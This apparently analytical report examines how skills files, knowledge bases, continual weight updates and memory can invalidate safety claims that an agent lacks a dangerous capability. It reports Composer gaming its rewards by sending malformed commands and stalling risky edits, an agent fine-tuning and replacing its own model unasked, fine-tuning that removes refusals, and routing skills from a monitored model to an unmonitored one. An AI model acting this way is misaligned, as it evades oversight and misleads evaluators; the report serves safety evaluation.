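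Agents from different companies can use the same skill files. Li and colleagues ran their tests in Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenHands. *Building an internal agent* describes how engineers at the company Imprint added skills to their own agent, although the author had first wondered whether prompts and tools were enough. People who aren't programmers can also write skills, and Anthropic mentions product managers and analysts who write them about their own work. A model's developer may never see most of these files.

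### What human-written skills add

SkillsBench has 87 tasks in eight areas, each with a fixed set of files, a reference solution and an automatic test. People wrote the skills, which had to cover a type of problem rather than one answer. Reviewers rejected skills that gave away details of the solution. Li and colleagues ran every task three times with its skills and three times without, using 18 combinations of model and scaffold.

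The average success rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points. The gains also differed between areas:

| Area | Gain in points | Success with skills | Success without skills | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 28.8 | 70.8% | 42.0% | 14 |
| Media and content production | 24.1 | 47.4% | 23.3% | 5 |
| Cybersecurity | 18.9 | 48.4% | 29.5% | 7 |
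| Industrial and physical systems | 15.7 | 39.6% | 23.9% | 14 |
| Finance and economics | 14.2 | 33.3% | 19.1% | 9 |
| Office work | 12.6 | 53.0% | 40.5% | 14 |
| Software engineering | 11.6 | 49.2% | 37.6% | 16 |
| Mathematics and operations research | 9.7 | 55.4% | 45.7% | 8 |

These averages probably overstate what skills add to ordinary work. Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and they chose skills in the top quarter for quality. On their 12-point scale, the benchmark's skills averaged 10.1, compared with 6.2 for public skills. The study also had no control in which agents received irrelevant text of the same length.

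When judging claims that agents cannot do something, the tasks they always failed without skills matter more than the average. With a skill, successes at analysing a set of hedge funds' regulatory filings rose from 0 to 37 of 54 runs, and successes on an intrusion-detection task rose from 0 to 44 of 54. Each of the 18 combinations tested had only three runs per task, so its failures alone are weak evidence of inability. But a tester who pooled all 54 runs without skills on either task would have concluded that these agents could not do it.

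A skill can improve an agent's performance without teaching the model much. When agents had to identify places at risk of flooding from records of river flow, those without a skill improvised statistical methods and succeeded in one run of 54. With a skill that named the standard method and the software functions that apply it, 37 runs succeeded. The models had probably met this method in training, so the skill may have elicited knowledge they already had. A tester could check by giving an agent only the method's name. If the agent then succeeds, the original test failed to elicit what the model already knew.

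Skills lowered the average success rate on 13 of the 87 tasks. The largest drop was 7.4 points, or four runs out of 54, which could easily be chance. However, Li and colleagues found plausible causes in the records, such as a skill that recommended an elaborate procedure where a simple one would do. The five tasks with the longest instructions gained only 0.7 points on average, and tasks with four or more skills gained about half as much as tasks with fewer.

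In one test, an agent session wrote skills for a task without solving it, and a fresh session then tried the task with them. Success was 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than without any skills in the three combinations tested. In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini CLI runs that Li and colleagues examined, the second session never opened the new skills. One skill gave the wrong unit, millimetres, for a file's measurements, and the agent's answer was wrong by a factor of a thousand. The drop in success is consistent with the gains Lin and colleagues found on SkillsBench tasks, because their agent wrote its skills after succeeding.

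### Skills that a stronger model writes for a weaker one

An agent can write better skills if it looks things up first. *OPENSKILL* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts with only a task's instructions and files. It searches documentation, code repositories and papers for methods, and runs a second search for facts it can use for checking, such as the number of rows in a public dataset. The model then drafts one to four skills, and a separate session writes tests based on those facts. If the skills fail the tests, the model revises them, for up to three rounds. The system never sees the benchmark's own tests.

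On SkillsBench, these skills raised the success rate of Opus 4.6 from 25.5% to 43.6%, almost matching the 44.5% it reached with human-written skills. GPT 5.2's rate rose from 25.0% to 42.1%, compared with 44.8% with human-written skills. These figures are not directly comparable with Li and colleagues' latest results because the benchmark's maintainers have since replaced some tasks and changed others (*Evolve Where It Matters*, 2026).

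Yan and colleagues then gave the skills that Opus 4.6 had written to four weaker models: Haiku 4.5, Qwen 3 Coder, DeepSeek V3 and Mistral Large 3. They report that the skills worked well on these models without changes. But skills from another method, AutoSkill, made the weaker models perform worse than they did with no skills.

Transfer works because finding a method is often harder than following it. Suppose a weak model has a 2% chance of finding the right procedure and a 60% chance of carrying it out correctly once found. Alone, it succeeds in 1.2% of attempts. If a stronger model finds the procedure and writes it down, the weak model succeeds in 60%, with no change to its weights. The 60% is also a ceiling, since a file can't help much with steps that the weak model can't perform. In Li and colleagues' tests, the weakest combination, OpenHands with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, rose only from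 16.0% to 20.1% with skills. GLM 5.1 rose from 32.7% to 58.4%, above the 51.5% that the best combination reached without skills.

Writing the skills took Yan and colleagues' system about 39 minutes per task, and nobody has to repeat that work for the next model. But the researchers tested each skill on the same task the system had written it for, so the experiment doesn't show that weaker models could use the skills on different tasks. The system's own tests matched the benchmark's results only 60.7% of the time. Without reliable feedback, someone using such a system for a dangerous task would often end up with a skill that doesn't work.

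A claim that a weaker model cannot do something can therefore become false when another company releases a stronger one. The stronger model's developer may monitor it and block dangerous requests, but a user could ask it for several harmless-looking skills and combine them on a weaker open-weight model, which nobody monitors when it runs on a private computer. The claim about the open-weight model would then depend partly on how well the other company's safeguards work.

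### Models trained without dangerous knowledge

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of filtering a model's training data to remove biology text that could be relevant to weapons. They flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list. In one version, they removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training data. In another, a small classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch.

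The filtered models knew much less about the removed topics and did about as well as an unfiltered model on other subjects. They also resisted attempts to restore that knowledge by fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. This looks like strong evidence for a claim that a model lacks a capability.

The same models could use the knowledge when it was supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and asked them with and without the abstract. Filtered models performed well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of chosen topics, stopped models from using the abstract. But no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with a passage that contained the answer.

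If a developer tested a filtered model only by fine-tuning it, a knowledge base could therefore undermine the developer's claim that the model lacks a capability. The size of this effect is uncertain. The questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so the test measured whether a model could find an answer in a paragraph, not whether it could plan a long project from many documents or correct mistakes along the way. These models were also small and hadn't been trained as assistants. A stronger model would probably make better use of the same documents.

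O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the information with a search tool could also read it without the model, so the model may add little. They also suggest that providers could filter certain topics out of a model's training data and give only trusted users access to a knowledge base on those topics. That restriction would be a safeguard, like an enforced reset.

### Whether the file or the model holds the capability

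The argument for holding a file's author responsible is strongest when the file contains a complete solution. A claim that covered such files would fail for almost any model, as would one that covered complete instructions in an agent's notes. The author also chose to publish the method, and the website hosting it can take it down, while the model's developer can neither decide whether it is published nor remove it.

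But many files don't contain a complete solution. A person who can't program couldn't use the flood skill to analyse river records, and the agents almost always failed without it. An evaluator can find out how much each part contributes by testing beginners with and without the file, and with and without the agent. Suppose the success rates are:

| | Without the file | With the file |
|---|---|---|
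| Beginner alone | 1% | 5% |
| Beginner with the agent | 3% | 60% |

The agent raises beginners' success rate by 2 percentage points without the file and by 55 with it. Crediting the file with the whole increase would be misleading, because beginners with only the file still fail 95% of the time. If they had succeeded 55% of the time with the file alone, the agent would have added only 5 points, and it would make more sense to focus on the file's author.

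Whether the inability claim is true also doesn't depend on who is responsible for an attack. A court might hold a skill's author liable, but the agent would still have made the attack possible. The claim should therefore cover files that people are likely to use. A developer could reasonably leave out a file if a beginner who had it would succeed almost as often without the agent.

A developer can't foresee every file, so the claim could be limited to files that are public on the test date and files that the strongest available models can write from public sources. The margin of safety would have to cover private files. A new public skill that lets the agent pass a proxy task would void the claim, as new weights or a new tool would. A developer of a hosted model could also allow only approved skills, but it would then be relying on a safeguard.

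### Choosing a representative set of files

A safety claim has to hold even when the agent has the most helpful skill file, so an evaluator should search for that file. A random sample of public skills would be a poor test, because most would be irrelevant to the dangerous task and many would be badly written. A reasonable set would include the most widely used skills in the relevant area and those rated best in a quality review. Experts could add skills that stop short of a complete solution, and a strong model with web access could write others. The evaluator would combine these with the plug-ins and knowledge bases that customers commonly install.

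The evaluator should test the files one at a time and in small groups, since adding more can reduce the benefit. Results also depend on the scaffold. With skills, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 60.8% of the time in Gemini CLI and 52.8% in OpenHands. The evaluator should also check that the agent opened the file, because if it didn't, a failure isn't evidence of how much the skill could help.

The evaluator could first test this way of choosing files on harmless tasks where a good skill is known to help. The team would assemble its set of files without seeing that skill. If, for example, the known skill raises success from 0% to 80% and the team's best file reaches only 20%, the team would probably miss important files for dangerous tasks too. Yan and colleagues' results suggest that a strong model shouldn't do this work alone. Model-written skills nearly matched human-written ones on average, but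 on manufacturing tasks they left Opus 4.6's success rate at 0%, while human-written skills raised it to 46.7%.

The evaluator would then freeze the set and ask a second team to beat it, using files the first team hadn't tried and any published since. Some new file will often do slightly better. If $n$ tested files and $m$ new ones come from the same population, and no two are equally helpful, the chance that the best of them all is a new one is

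$$\frac{m}{n+m}.$$

With 400 tested files and 100 new ones, that is 20%. The set is sufficient if the second team's files raise the score only slightly and the highest score still leaves the planned margin below the dangerous level, even if someone later writes a better file. If one new file raises the score by 15 points, the first search missed something important, and the evaluator should widen the set and repeat the test.

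Even a sufficient set of skills will become outdated as people and models write better ones. *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* (Ding, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the existing skill benchmarks and found none that tracks whether a skill improves over repeated rounds of feedback. Evaluators therefore have little basis for predicting how long a set will last, and would have to repeat the second team's search at regular intervals and whenever a much stronger model appears.

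## Learning that changes the model's weights after release

Notes, skills and files change what a model reads or runs, but not the weights the developer tested. Some systems also update the weights after release. People disagree about whether these updates pose a different kind of problem for an inability claim, or whether the weights are just another place for an agent to store what it has learned.

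The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers learning stored in weights different in kind from learning stored as text, partly because lessons are much harder to remove from weights. New lessons can also overwrite the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, because both are stored in the same weights. Capabilities can drift too, as with Clymer and colleagues' model that learned from biology professors. The initiative gives a similar example, in which a coding assistant gradually gets better at exploiting vulnerabilities because it learns from security researchers. A context window limits how much text a model can use at once, but nothing comparable limits how far repeated updates can change the weights.

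Other researchers treat notes and weights as parts of one process. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn from experience, counts updates to either as continual learning. A researcher's essay, *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, calls the boundary between learning in context and learning in weights artificial. For example, a system could write notes during the day and train on them at night.

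Updating a shared model's weights has an advantage for testing over letting agents save notes. The developer has a copy of the exact model all its customers use and can test it, but it seldom has a copy of every customer's notes.

### How developers update weights after release

The oldest method is periodic fine-tuning. The developer collects records of use, keeps the sessions it wants the model to imitate and trains on them. The training software calculates the probability the model assigns to each word in those sessions, given the text before it, and adjusts the weights slightly to raise it. The developer then tests the new version and releases it, perhaps months after the last one.

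An adapter makes this cheaper. The software freezes each large table of weights $W$ and trains two thin tables, $B$ and $A$, whose product it adds:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, together they contain about 131,000, less than 1% as many. The original weights don't change, so the operator can unload the adapter. Transformer compares adapters to sticky notes in a cookbook and suggests that they are unlikely to hold a large change of skill. Google already lets customers train adapters for its Gemini models.

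Reinforcement learning from live use doesn't need demonstrations, so the model can learn methods that no person showed it. The software records what the model did and works out a reward from what happened next, such as whether a programmer kept the code it wrote. Training then makes well-rewarded actions more likely and badly rewarded ones less likely.

In test-time training, the software briefly trains the model on the task it has been given. For a visual puzzle with three worked examples, it might train on those examples and on rotated and mirrored copies of them. It usually discards the update after the model answers, but anyone can repeat the process on the next task, so testers should treat it as a form of elicitation. Google's Titans design does something similar continuously. According to the publication Transformer, a small memory module updates its own weights when an input differs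 from what it predicted, while the main model stays frozen.

A model can also write the material for its own training, as in the MIT system described below.

### Abilities that seem to disappear

Catastrophic forgetting happens when later training substantially degrades abilities a model already had. Many tasks share the same weights, so a change that helps with a new task can harm an old one.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* that a model can stop answering questions correctly while keeping the knowledge it needs to answer them. So an agent that gets worse at breaking into servers after months of learning office work may not have lost the ability.

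Zheng and colleagues trained a new language model on invented biographies of 100,000 people and taught it to answer questions about them. Then they taught it facts about 20,000 more people. Within 150 training steps, its accuracy on questions about the first group fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. To find out whether the facts were gone, they briefly retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. The model answered nearly all of the test questions correctly when they did this within the first 150 steps, and 96% when they waited until the end of training. The retraining questions didn't contain the test answers, so the model had kept most of the facts and lost only the ability to apply them to that kind of question.

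The same happened with refusals. One version of Llama 2 refused every harmful request in a test. After training on ten examples that presented it as completely obedient, it refused none. Training it on ten examples of refusals then brought the refusal rate back to about 99%.

If an updated model fails a proxy task, a tester can't conclude that the ability is gone. The tester has to repeat the fine-tuning that supported the original claim and see whether the ability comes back. A malicious user with access to the weights could use the same fine-tuning to try to recover it.

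Recovery can require a lot of old data. The biography experiment used half of the old questions. Some losses are also easier to prevent than others. Zheng and colleagues tested several ways to reduce forgetting without keeping old data. The best existing method they tried left the model with 22% accuracy on old tasks, while freezing the model's lowest layers left it with 44%.

Researchers also disagree about whether larger models forget less. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that they do, especially after extensive initial training, and notes that developers already train language models in several very different stages without ruining them. Transformer mentions evidence that larger language models may forget more. Some of this disagreement might come from studies that measure a drop in score without checking whether the model still has the knowledge.

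### SEAL

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, built a system at MIT called SEAL, in which a model writes its own training material. They call each piece of material a self-edit. When the model had to learn facts from short passages, the system worked in four steps:

1. The model reads a passage and writes several self-edits, each a list of statements that follow from the passage.
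2. For each self-edit, the software makes a copy of the model and trains an adapter for it on those statements.
3. Each copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The software finds the self-edit whose copy scored highest, and trains the original model to write more like it.

The copies learn about the passage, and the original model learns to write useful notes. Zweiger and colleagues ran two rounds of this training, each with 50 passages, on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They then tested the model on new passages, training it on either one passage at a time or 200 together.

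| Training material | Accuracy, one passage | Accuracy, 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and the model's notes, before the reward loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and GPT-4.1's notes | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and the model's notes, after the reward loop | 47.0% | 43.8% |

The small model's notes did better than those of GPT-4.1, a much more capable model. The lead is too small to mean much with one passage, but with 200 passages it is 4.4 points, or about 43 of 974 questions. The comparison favours the small model, because it had been trained to write notes for this purpose and GPT-4.1 hadn't.

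Zweiger and colleagues chose passages that the model could fully understand when they were in its context window. For plain facts in this experiment, a text file containing the passages would therefore probably have helped the model more than any of these weight updates.

SEAL is better known for a result on ARC puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Zweiger and colleagues used a model with only about one billion parameters. Each self-edit was a training plan instead of notes, and specified which altered copies of the examples to train on, how large each adjustment to the weights should be and how many times to repeat the training data. The researchers ran the reward loop on 11 puzzles, then tested the model on eight others with five self-edits for each.

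The model solved none of the eight puzzles when it only read the examples. With training plans it wrote before the reward loop, 20% of its attempts succeeded. With plans it wrote afterwards, 72.5% did, or 29 out of 40 attempts. A column in Mint mistakenly says the model went from solving no puzzles to solving over 70% of them.

The researchers had also kept only puzzles that the model could solve with the best training plan people had already devised, and that plan succeeded on all eight. The result is therefore weak evidence of how many ARC puzzles such a model could solve in general. On these puzzles, a tester would have recorded 0% by only prompting the model and 100% by fine-tuning it with the known plan. The initial 0% was a failure of elicitation that the model learned to correct partly, though it still did worse than the human experts. The result is still a warning for testers, because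 a deployed model could correct such a failure with no expert present.

SEAL did not prevent forgetting when Zweiger and colleagues updated the model on one passage after another. Its scores on earlier passages gradually declined, although they didn't collapse. The method also needs questions with known answers, and each self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds to evaluate. A follow-up, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that improves the scaffold, whereas SEAL's self-edits only choose data and settings for a fixed training procedure.

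### Continual Learning as a Service

*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) tested a prototype that trains an agent while it works. The software saves each of the agent's attempts with a reward. A separate process repeatedly picks a random batch of saved attempts, trains an adapter on them and loads the new adapter into the running model. Each attempt can contribute to many updates, which helps because a deployed agent can't replay a real situation.

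In the experiment, a small open model, Qwen3-8B, had to obey complicated rules while another model tried to persuade it to break them. The attacking model changed its approach as the agent improved. Fallah and colleagues divided 100 scenarios into five groups, saved the agent after each group and tested every saved version on all five. The forgetting column gives the average drop from an agent's best score on a group to its final score.

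| Method | Final success, all groups | Success on groups not yet seen | Forgetting, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 27.2% | – | – |
| Earlier examples in the context window | 24.1% | 28.3% | 8.9 |
| Weight updates, best method | 75.2% | 61.2% | 4.2 |

The best method trained the model to respond as it would if it had seen written feedback on its attempt. Two methods that used only numerical rewards reached 49.0% and 43.9%.

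This is the clearest evidence here that updating weights can add something that text doesn't. But the agent without weight updates received only examples from earlier scenarios, not the organised notes that worked well in ACE and ReasoningBank, so a better text memory might have narrowed the gap. The agent also followed the rules 54.3% of the time before the researchers introduced the adaptive attacker, so it wasn't learning a task it had always failed.

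Fallah and colleagues measured forgetting only on earlier groups of the same task, so their figure doesn't cover the model's other abilities. They also found that training could go wrong suddenly. With one method, reusing each attempt for up to 25 updates improved results, but reusing it for up to 50 made training unstable.

### Products that learn from their users

Cursor, which makes programming software, updates the weights of its Composer model from live use. It described the method in March 2026, according to Daily Dose of Data Science. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor collects billions of tokens from customers' sessions, turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts all of the model's weights and tests the result. Customers get the new version if there are no significant regressions. The cycle takes about five hours.

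The gains so far are modest. In a comparison with real users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Each update probably changes very little, but a model updated every five hours gets 144 updates in 30 days.

Composer also learned to avoid negative rewards. Cursor discarded examples where the model sent a malformed command to a tool, and the model began sending malformed commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later, it asked the user questions to put off risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed both behaviors and changed the rewards. A model that learns to avoid hard tasks will look less capable in tests than it is, which is another reason to repeat elicitation after updates.

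Customers can also do this kind of training themselves. *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI* (Dotson, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Foundry platform now lets organisations use their own data to apply reinforcement learning to supported models. Each improvement becomes the baseline for the next, so gradual gains in a dangerous capability could add up unnoticed, as with the marginal claims described earlier.

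### An agent that replaced its own model

Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026, describes an experiment in which nobody decided that the model should learn, unlike in the systems covered so far. Irregular, an AI security company, used the same open model to power both an application that translated plain requests into an invented query language and the coding agent that maintained the application. TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* identifies the model as one of Alibaba's Qwen family.

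The application got every query wrong in an initial test. The researchers told the agent that users were getting incorrect answers and asked it to fix this, without mentioning training. The agent concluded that the shared model was the cause, fine-tuned it and put the new version into service. The new version then ran both the application and later sessions of the coding agent.

Irregular's summary describes in general terms how often models proposed and completed fine-tuning. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested doing so, but they completed the whole update less reliably. They were more likely to propose it when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less likely when the application's code had an obvious fix.

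The updates also had side effects. The researchers had planted six made-up pieces of private information in the training data, and according to TechRadar, the updated model could reproduce three of them without access to the source. In another test, the agent's training removed a refusal that the researchers had taught the model.

The experiment differs from ordinary use because Irregular gave the agent access to the weights, the training tools and the means of deployment, while most customers of a commercial model can't access its weights. Companies that run open models on their own machines sometimes have all three in one place. The experiment also provides little evidence about dangerous abilities because it used an invented language, and a page of notes on the language's grammar might have fixed the application just as well.

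Even so, it exposes a gap in claims that become void when the weights change, because that condition works only if somebody notices the change. An operator who only empties the agent's notes every week would leave the replaced model in place. Irregular recommends controlling whether an agent may modify a model at all, and separately evaluating and approving any model that results.

### Forecasts about continual learning

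Dwarkesh Patel and Ilya Sutskever consider continual learning a major unsolved problem, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Sholto Douglas are more optimistic. Transformer attributes the difficulty to forgetting. The human brain largely avoids this forgetting because the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and with less interference between them, while the neocortex learns more gradually. In its January 2026 post, the Oxford initiative expected strong commercial pressure for models that learn in use, but thought frontier models were still fairly far from doing so at scale.

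*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests, based on recent research, that updating a model's weights after release may be closer to practical use than people assume. One idea that encouraged optimists was Google's Nested Learning, from November 2025, in which parts of a model update at different speeds. A Mint columnist who is a technology lawyer thinks developers will release such models soon and that probably only safety concerns are holding them back.

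*What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that scale has already reduced forgetting substantially, and that models are weakest at cumulative learning, in which each lesson makes the next one easier. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns another one faster, but language models don't reliably gain as much from what they have already learned. The essay says that existing methods might be enough if developers combined them, and that developers don't do so partly because updating a model frequently, or separately for each user, is expensive.

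Some people doubt that weight updates are necessary. *When Memories Get Good* predicts that better text memory will make continual learning quite useful over 2026 and 2027 without a breakthrough. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in Transformer, thinks language models would transform the world even if they never learned continually.

Later evidence partly supports the optimists. Cursor described its five-hour cycle about two months after the Oxford post. In November 2026, researchers at six American universities reported that a 27-billion-parameter model had improved itself by editing its weights directly, with no training. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), the best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The model withdrew five of its edits across eight sessions, and smaller models either changed nothing or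 broke themselves. Each session began from the original weights, so the gains didn't accumulate. The Rio Times, whose automated newsroom wrote the article, found no independent replication.

These systems improved at narrow tasks where someone had supplied a way to score the results. None of them learned a new field from one customer's work and kept that knowledge in its weights, which is closer to what Patel thinks is missing. But an inability claim could fail well before that happens, because a narrow improvement at the dangerous task is enough.

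### Measuring drift per update

One proposal mentioned earlier would limit how far updates may take a model from the tested version. The Oxford initiative calls such limits drift bounds and would have evaluators test the model again if it exceeds one. It acknowledges that nobody has a mature theory of drift bounds, and choosing the distance is difficult.

Counting how many weights have changed would be a poor way to monitor a model for capability gains. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* describes an MIT blog post in which GPT-6 Astra repaired a known flaw in a small model by editing its weights. The Rio Times reports that Astra changed 0.016% of them, and that the small model's score on 500 maths problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The model had been repeating itself endlessly, so it could presumably do much of the maths already. But a monitor that ignored changes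 to fewer than 0.1% of the weights would have missed the improvement.

It makes more sense to measure drift in the score on the proxy tasks. Suppose each update changes that score by $\mu$ points on average, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and that the changes are independent. After $n$ updates, a cautious estimate of the total rise is

$$n\mu + 2\sigma\sqrt{n}.$$

In the earlier invented example, the agent starts at 20 and the developer wants it to stay at or below 40. If $\mu$ is 0.1 and $\sigma$ is 0.5, the estimate reaches 20 points after 100 updates. With an update every five hours, the claim would hold for about three weeks. Even if the updates had no upward trend, it would hold for only 400 updates, or about twelve weeks, because random changes can also accumulate.

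Those figures are for one shared model. If 10,000 customers each had an adapter that drifted separately, the developer would have to plan for the one that drifted furthest, and the claim would hold for only about 56 updates.

No affordable test can detect a change of 0.1 points after a single update. A developer can instead compare the model after 100 updates with the released version. With 1,000 test items, this comparison would measure the average change per update to within about 0.04 points. To estimate $\sigma$, the developer could train several copies of the model on different samples of the same deployment data and measure the spread of their scores.

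The released and updated models should get the same fine-tuning on demonstrations before the test. Otherwise the updated model might seem weaker because it has forgotten skills that fine-tuning could recover, or because it has learned to avoid hard tasks. The developer should also record how many demonstrations each model needs to pass. If the released model needs 5,000 to pass an easier version of a proxy task and the updated one needs 800, the updated model has moved closer to the dangerous capability even if both still fail the full task.

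The original results would still hold if the two fine-tuned scores stayed within a point or two of each other over at least as many updates as the claim covers. The developer should repeat the comparison with less typical data, such as a stream of mostly conversations with specialists in the dangerous field. Even then, some gaps in knowledge may close slowly, since O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on relevant biology text. A model that already has the facts and needs only a better method could change much faster.

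Evaluators also have to keep the test out of the training data. The Oxford initiative warns that a model that learns from all its interactions will learn from its evaluations too, and may get better at passing them without becoming safer. Evaluators should therefore test a saved copy with learning switched off. The initiative hopes researchers will eventually be able to inspect a model's internal workings after every batch of updates, which might reveal a change before it affects behaviour. But current methods describe a model whose weights don't change. They would also be easier to apply to refusals, where researchers can check whether a known mechanism is still present, than to a new dangerous ability, whose mechanism nobody has identified yet.

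## Testing an agent after it has accumulated memory and skills

Evaluators could give an agent months' worth of work in a few days and then run their proxy tasks on it with everything it has saved. Supporters think such tests can show before release what an agent will be able to do after long use, which would let a developer use them to support a claim about the whole deployment period. Sceptics think a manufactured history leaves out too much of what shapes an agent in real use. If they are right, the developer has to keep testing agents in use or limit what the agents can store.

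Most tests start cold, whereas a warm-start test begins with state the agent has already accumulated.

### How to run a warm-start test

Suppose testers want to know what the web-hosting agent could do after 150 tasks. They could proceed as follows:

1. They fix the weights, tools and scaffold, so that only the agent's store can change.
2. They prepare a stream of 150 ordinary tasks, such as moving a website or recovering a server. They set aside 50 other tasks for testing, including the proxy tasks and easier versions of them.
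3. The agent works through the stream and saves notes and scripts as it would for a customer. The testers copy its store after 10, 30, 70 and 150 tasks.
4. They load each copy into a fresh session and run the test tasks. The agent can read the store but can't add to it. Otherwise it would learn from the test, and the fiftieth test task would measure a different agent from the first.
5. They run the same test tasks with an empty store, using the same prompts and number of attempts.
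6. They repeat everything with the stream in a different order.

A read-only store prevents the agent from writing notes in the middle of a long task, which it can do when deployed. Testers can instead let the agent write to a temporary copy of the store and delete the copy after each test task.

The order of tasks could matter because agents build on what they have saved. For example, Voyager's function for smelting iron called its earlier function for making a furnace. If the web-hosting agent writes a useful script in its third task, it can build on that script in the 147 tasks that follow, but if the same task comes last, there are no later tasks in which to use the script. Each order may therefore produce a different agent. A claim that the agent can't do something has to cover the most capable of these, so the testers should report the highest score as well as the average.

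Five orders with four saved stores each give 20 versions of the agent. With 50 test tasks and ten attempts at each, testing them all takes 10,000 attempts, compared with 500 for the empty store alone. That is manageable for short puzzles, but for something like AISI's simulated network attack, at up to 100 million tokens per attempt, it could take a trillion tokens. Testers would probably have to use easier tasks for most of the stores and run the full attack with only a few of them.

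### Forward and backward transfer

Researchers who study continual learning use two measures of how learning one task affects performance on others. Forward transfer is the effect of earlier learning on tasks the agent hasn't practised yet. Backward transfer is the effect of later learning on tasks it has already practised, and it is negative when the agent forgets.

Let $S_{i,j}$ be the agent's score on test tasks of kind $j$ after it has practised the first $i$ kinds, with $S_{0,j}$ for an empty store. With $K$ kinds of task in the stream, one common way to define the two measures is

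$$\text{forward} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j=2}^{K}\left(S_{j-1,j} - S_{0,j}\right), \qquad \text{backward} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j=1}^{K-1}\left(S_{K,j} - S_{j,j}\right).$$

The scores below are invented. The agent practises server recovery, then database repair, then firewall settings. It never practises the proxy task, which is breaking into machines.

| State of the store | Recovery | Databases | Firewalls | Break-ins (proxy) |
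|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 40 | 30 | 20 | 4 |
| After recovery tasks | 70 | 38 | 24 | 5 |
| After database tasks | 64 | 66 | 36 | 9 |
| After firewall tasks | 61 | 60 | 72 | 18 |

Practising recovery raised the database score from 30 to 38 before the agent had practised any database tasks. Its firewall score had risen from 20 to 36 by the time it reached the firewall tasks. Forward transfer is the average of +8 and +16, or +12 points. Meanwhile, the recovery score fell from 70 to 61 and the database score from 66 to 60. Backward transfer is the average of −9 and −6, or −7.5 points.

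A customer would care about both numbers, but the last column matters most for a claim that the agent can't do something. The agent's score on break-ins rose by 14 points, although no task in the stream asked it to break into anything. Most of that rise came with the firewall tasks, so it would not have shown up in a stream without them.

Negative backward transfer offers little reassurance, because the agent's recovery notes may still be in the store, where a better search would find them. The recovery score also peaked after the first group of tasks, so testing only the final store would have given 61 instead of 70. If the proxy score peaked early too, a test at the end could miss a breach of the claim.

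### Unsafe behaviour as memory grows

*Remembering More, Risking More* ran this kind of test on office assistants that answer emails and keep schedules. One of its streams was an Enron employee's mailbox, with 1,867 emails from the 20 months before August 2001, as the company approached collapse. The emails became more frequent and more sensitive over that time, so a graph of violations couldn't isolate the effect of memory.

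To deal with this, the researchers kept the test emails fixed. After every 200 interactions in the stream, they reset the assistant, replayed the stream up to that point to rebuild its memory, and gave it the same 40 test emails without letting it save anything. It answered each email once with memory and once without. They attributed a violation to memory only if a judge model found the reply with memory unsafe and the reply without it safe, and if the unsafe content matched something the assistant had retrieved. In one illustration, a diabetic patient asks about medication and the assistant includes details from another diabetic patient's records.

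One study tested eight memory designs on the Enron emails and on two synthetic streams of about 4,000 interactions each, one for a medical practice and one for a university registrar. On the synthetic streams, the rate of violations caused by memory rose to about 30–50% for designs that keep messages for a long time and search them broadly. It stayed fairly flat, often between 10% and 20%, for a design that favours recent messages. Rates on the Enron emails were lower but also rose.

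Shuffling the stream in blocks of 50 interactions largely preserved the trend. The trend also persisted when every interaction was shuffled separately, although the rate dropped substantially for a design that arranges memories in a tree. The memory's contents therefore mattered more than the order in which they arrived. This may not hold for skills, which can depend on one another more directly than emails do.

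The size of these rates means little by itself, because the test emails had already led at least one design to a violation in a pilot run and the judge was too strict. Randomly chosen emails showed the same upward trend at lower rates. When people checked 855 pairs of replies, they agreed with only 81 of the 161 violations that the judge had attributed to memory. *Remembering More, Risking More* argues that such errors raise the rate equally at every point and so can't create a trend. This is doubtful for errors in which the judge mistook a person's own data for somebody else's, because a fuller memory gives the assistant more of that person's data to repeat.

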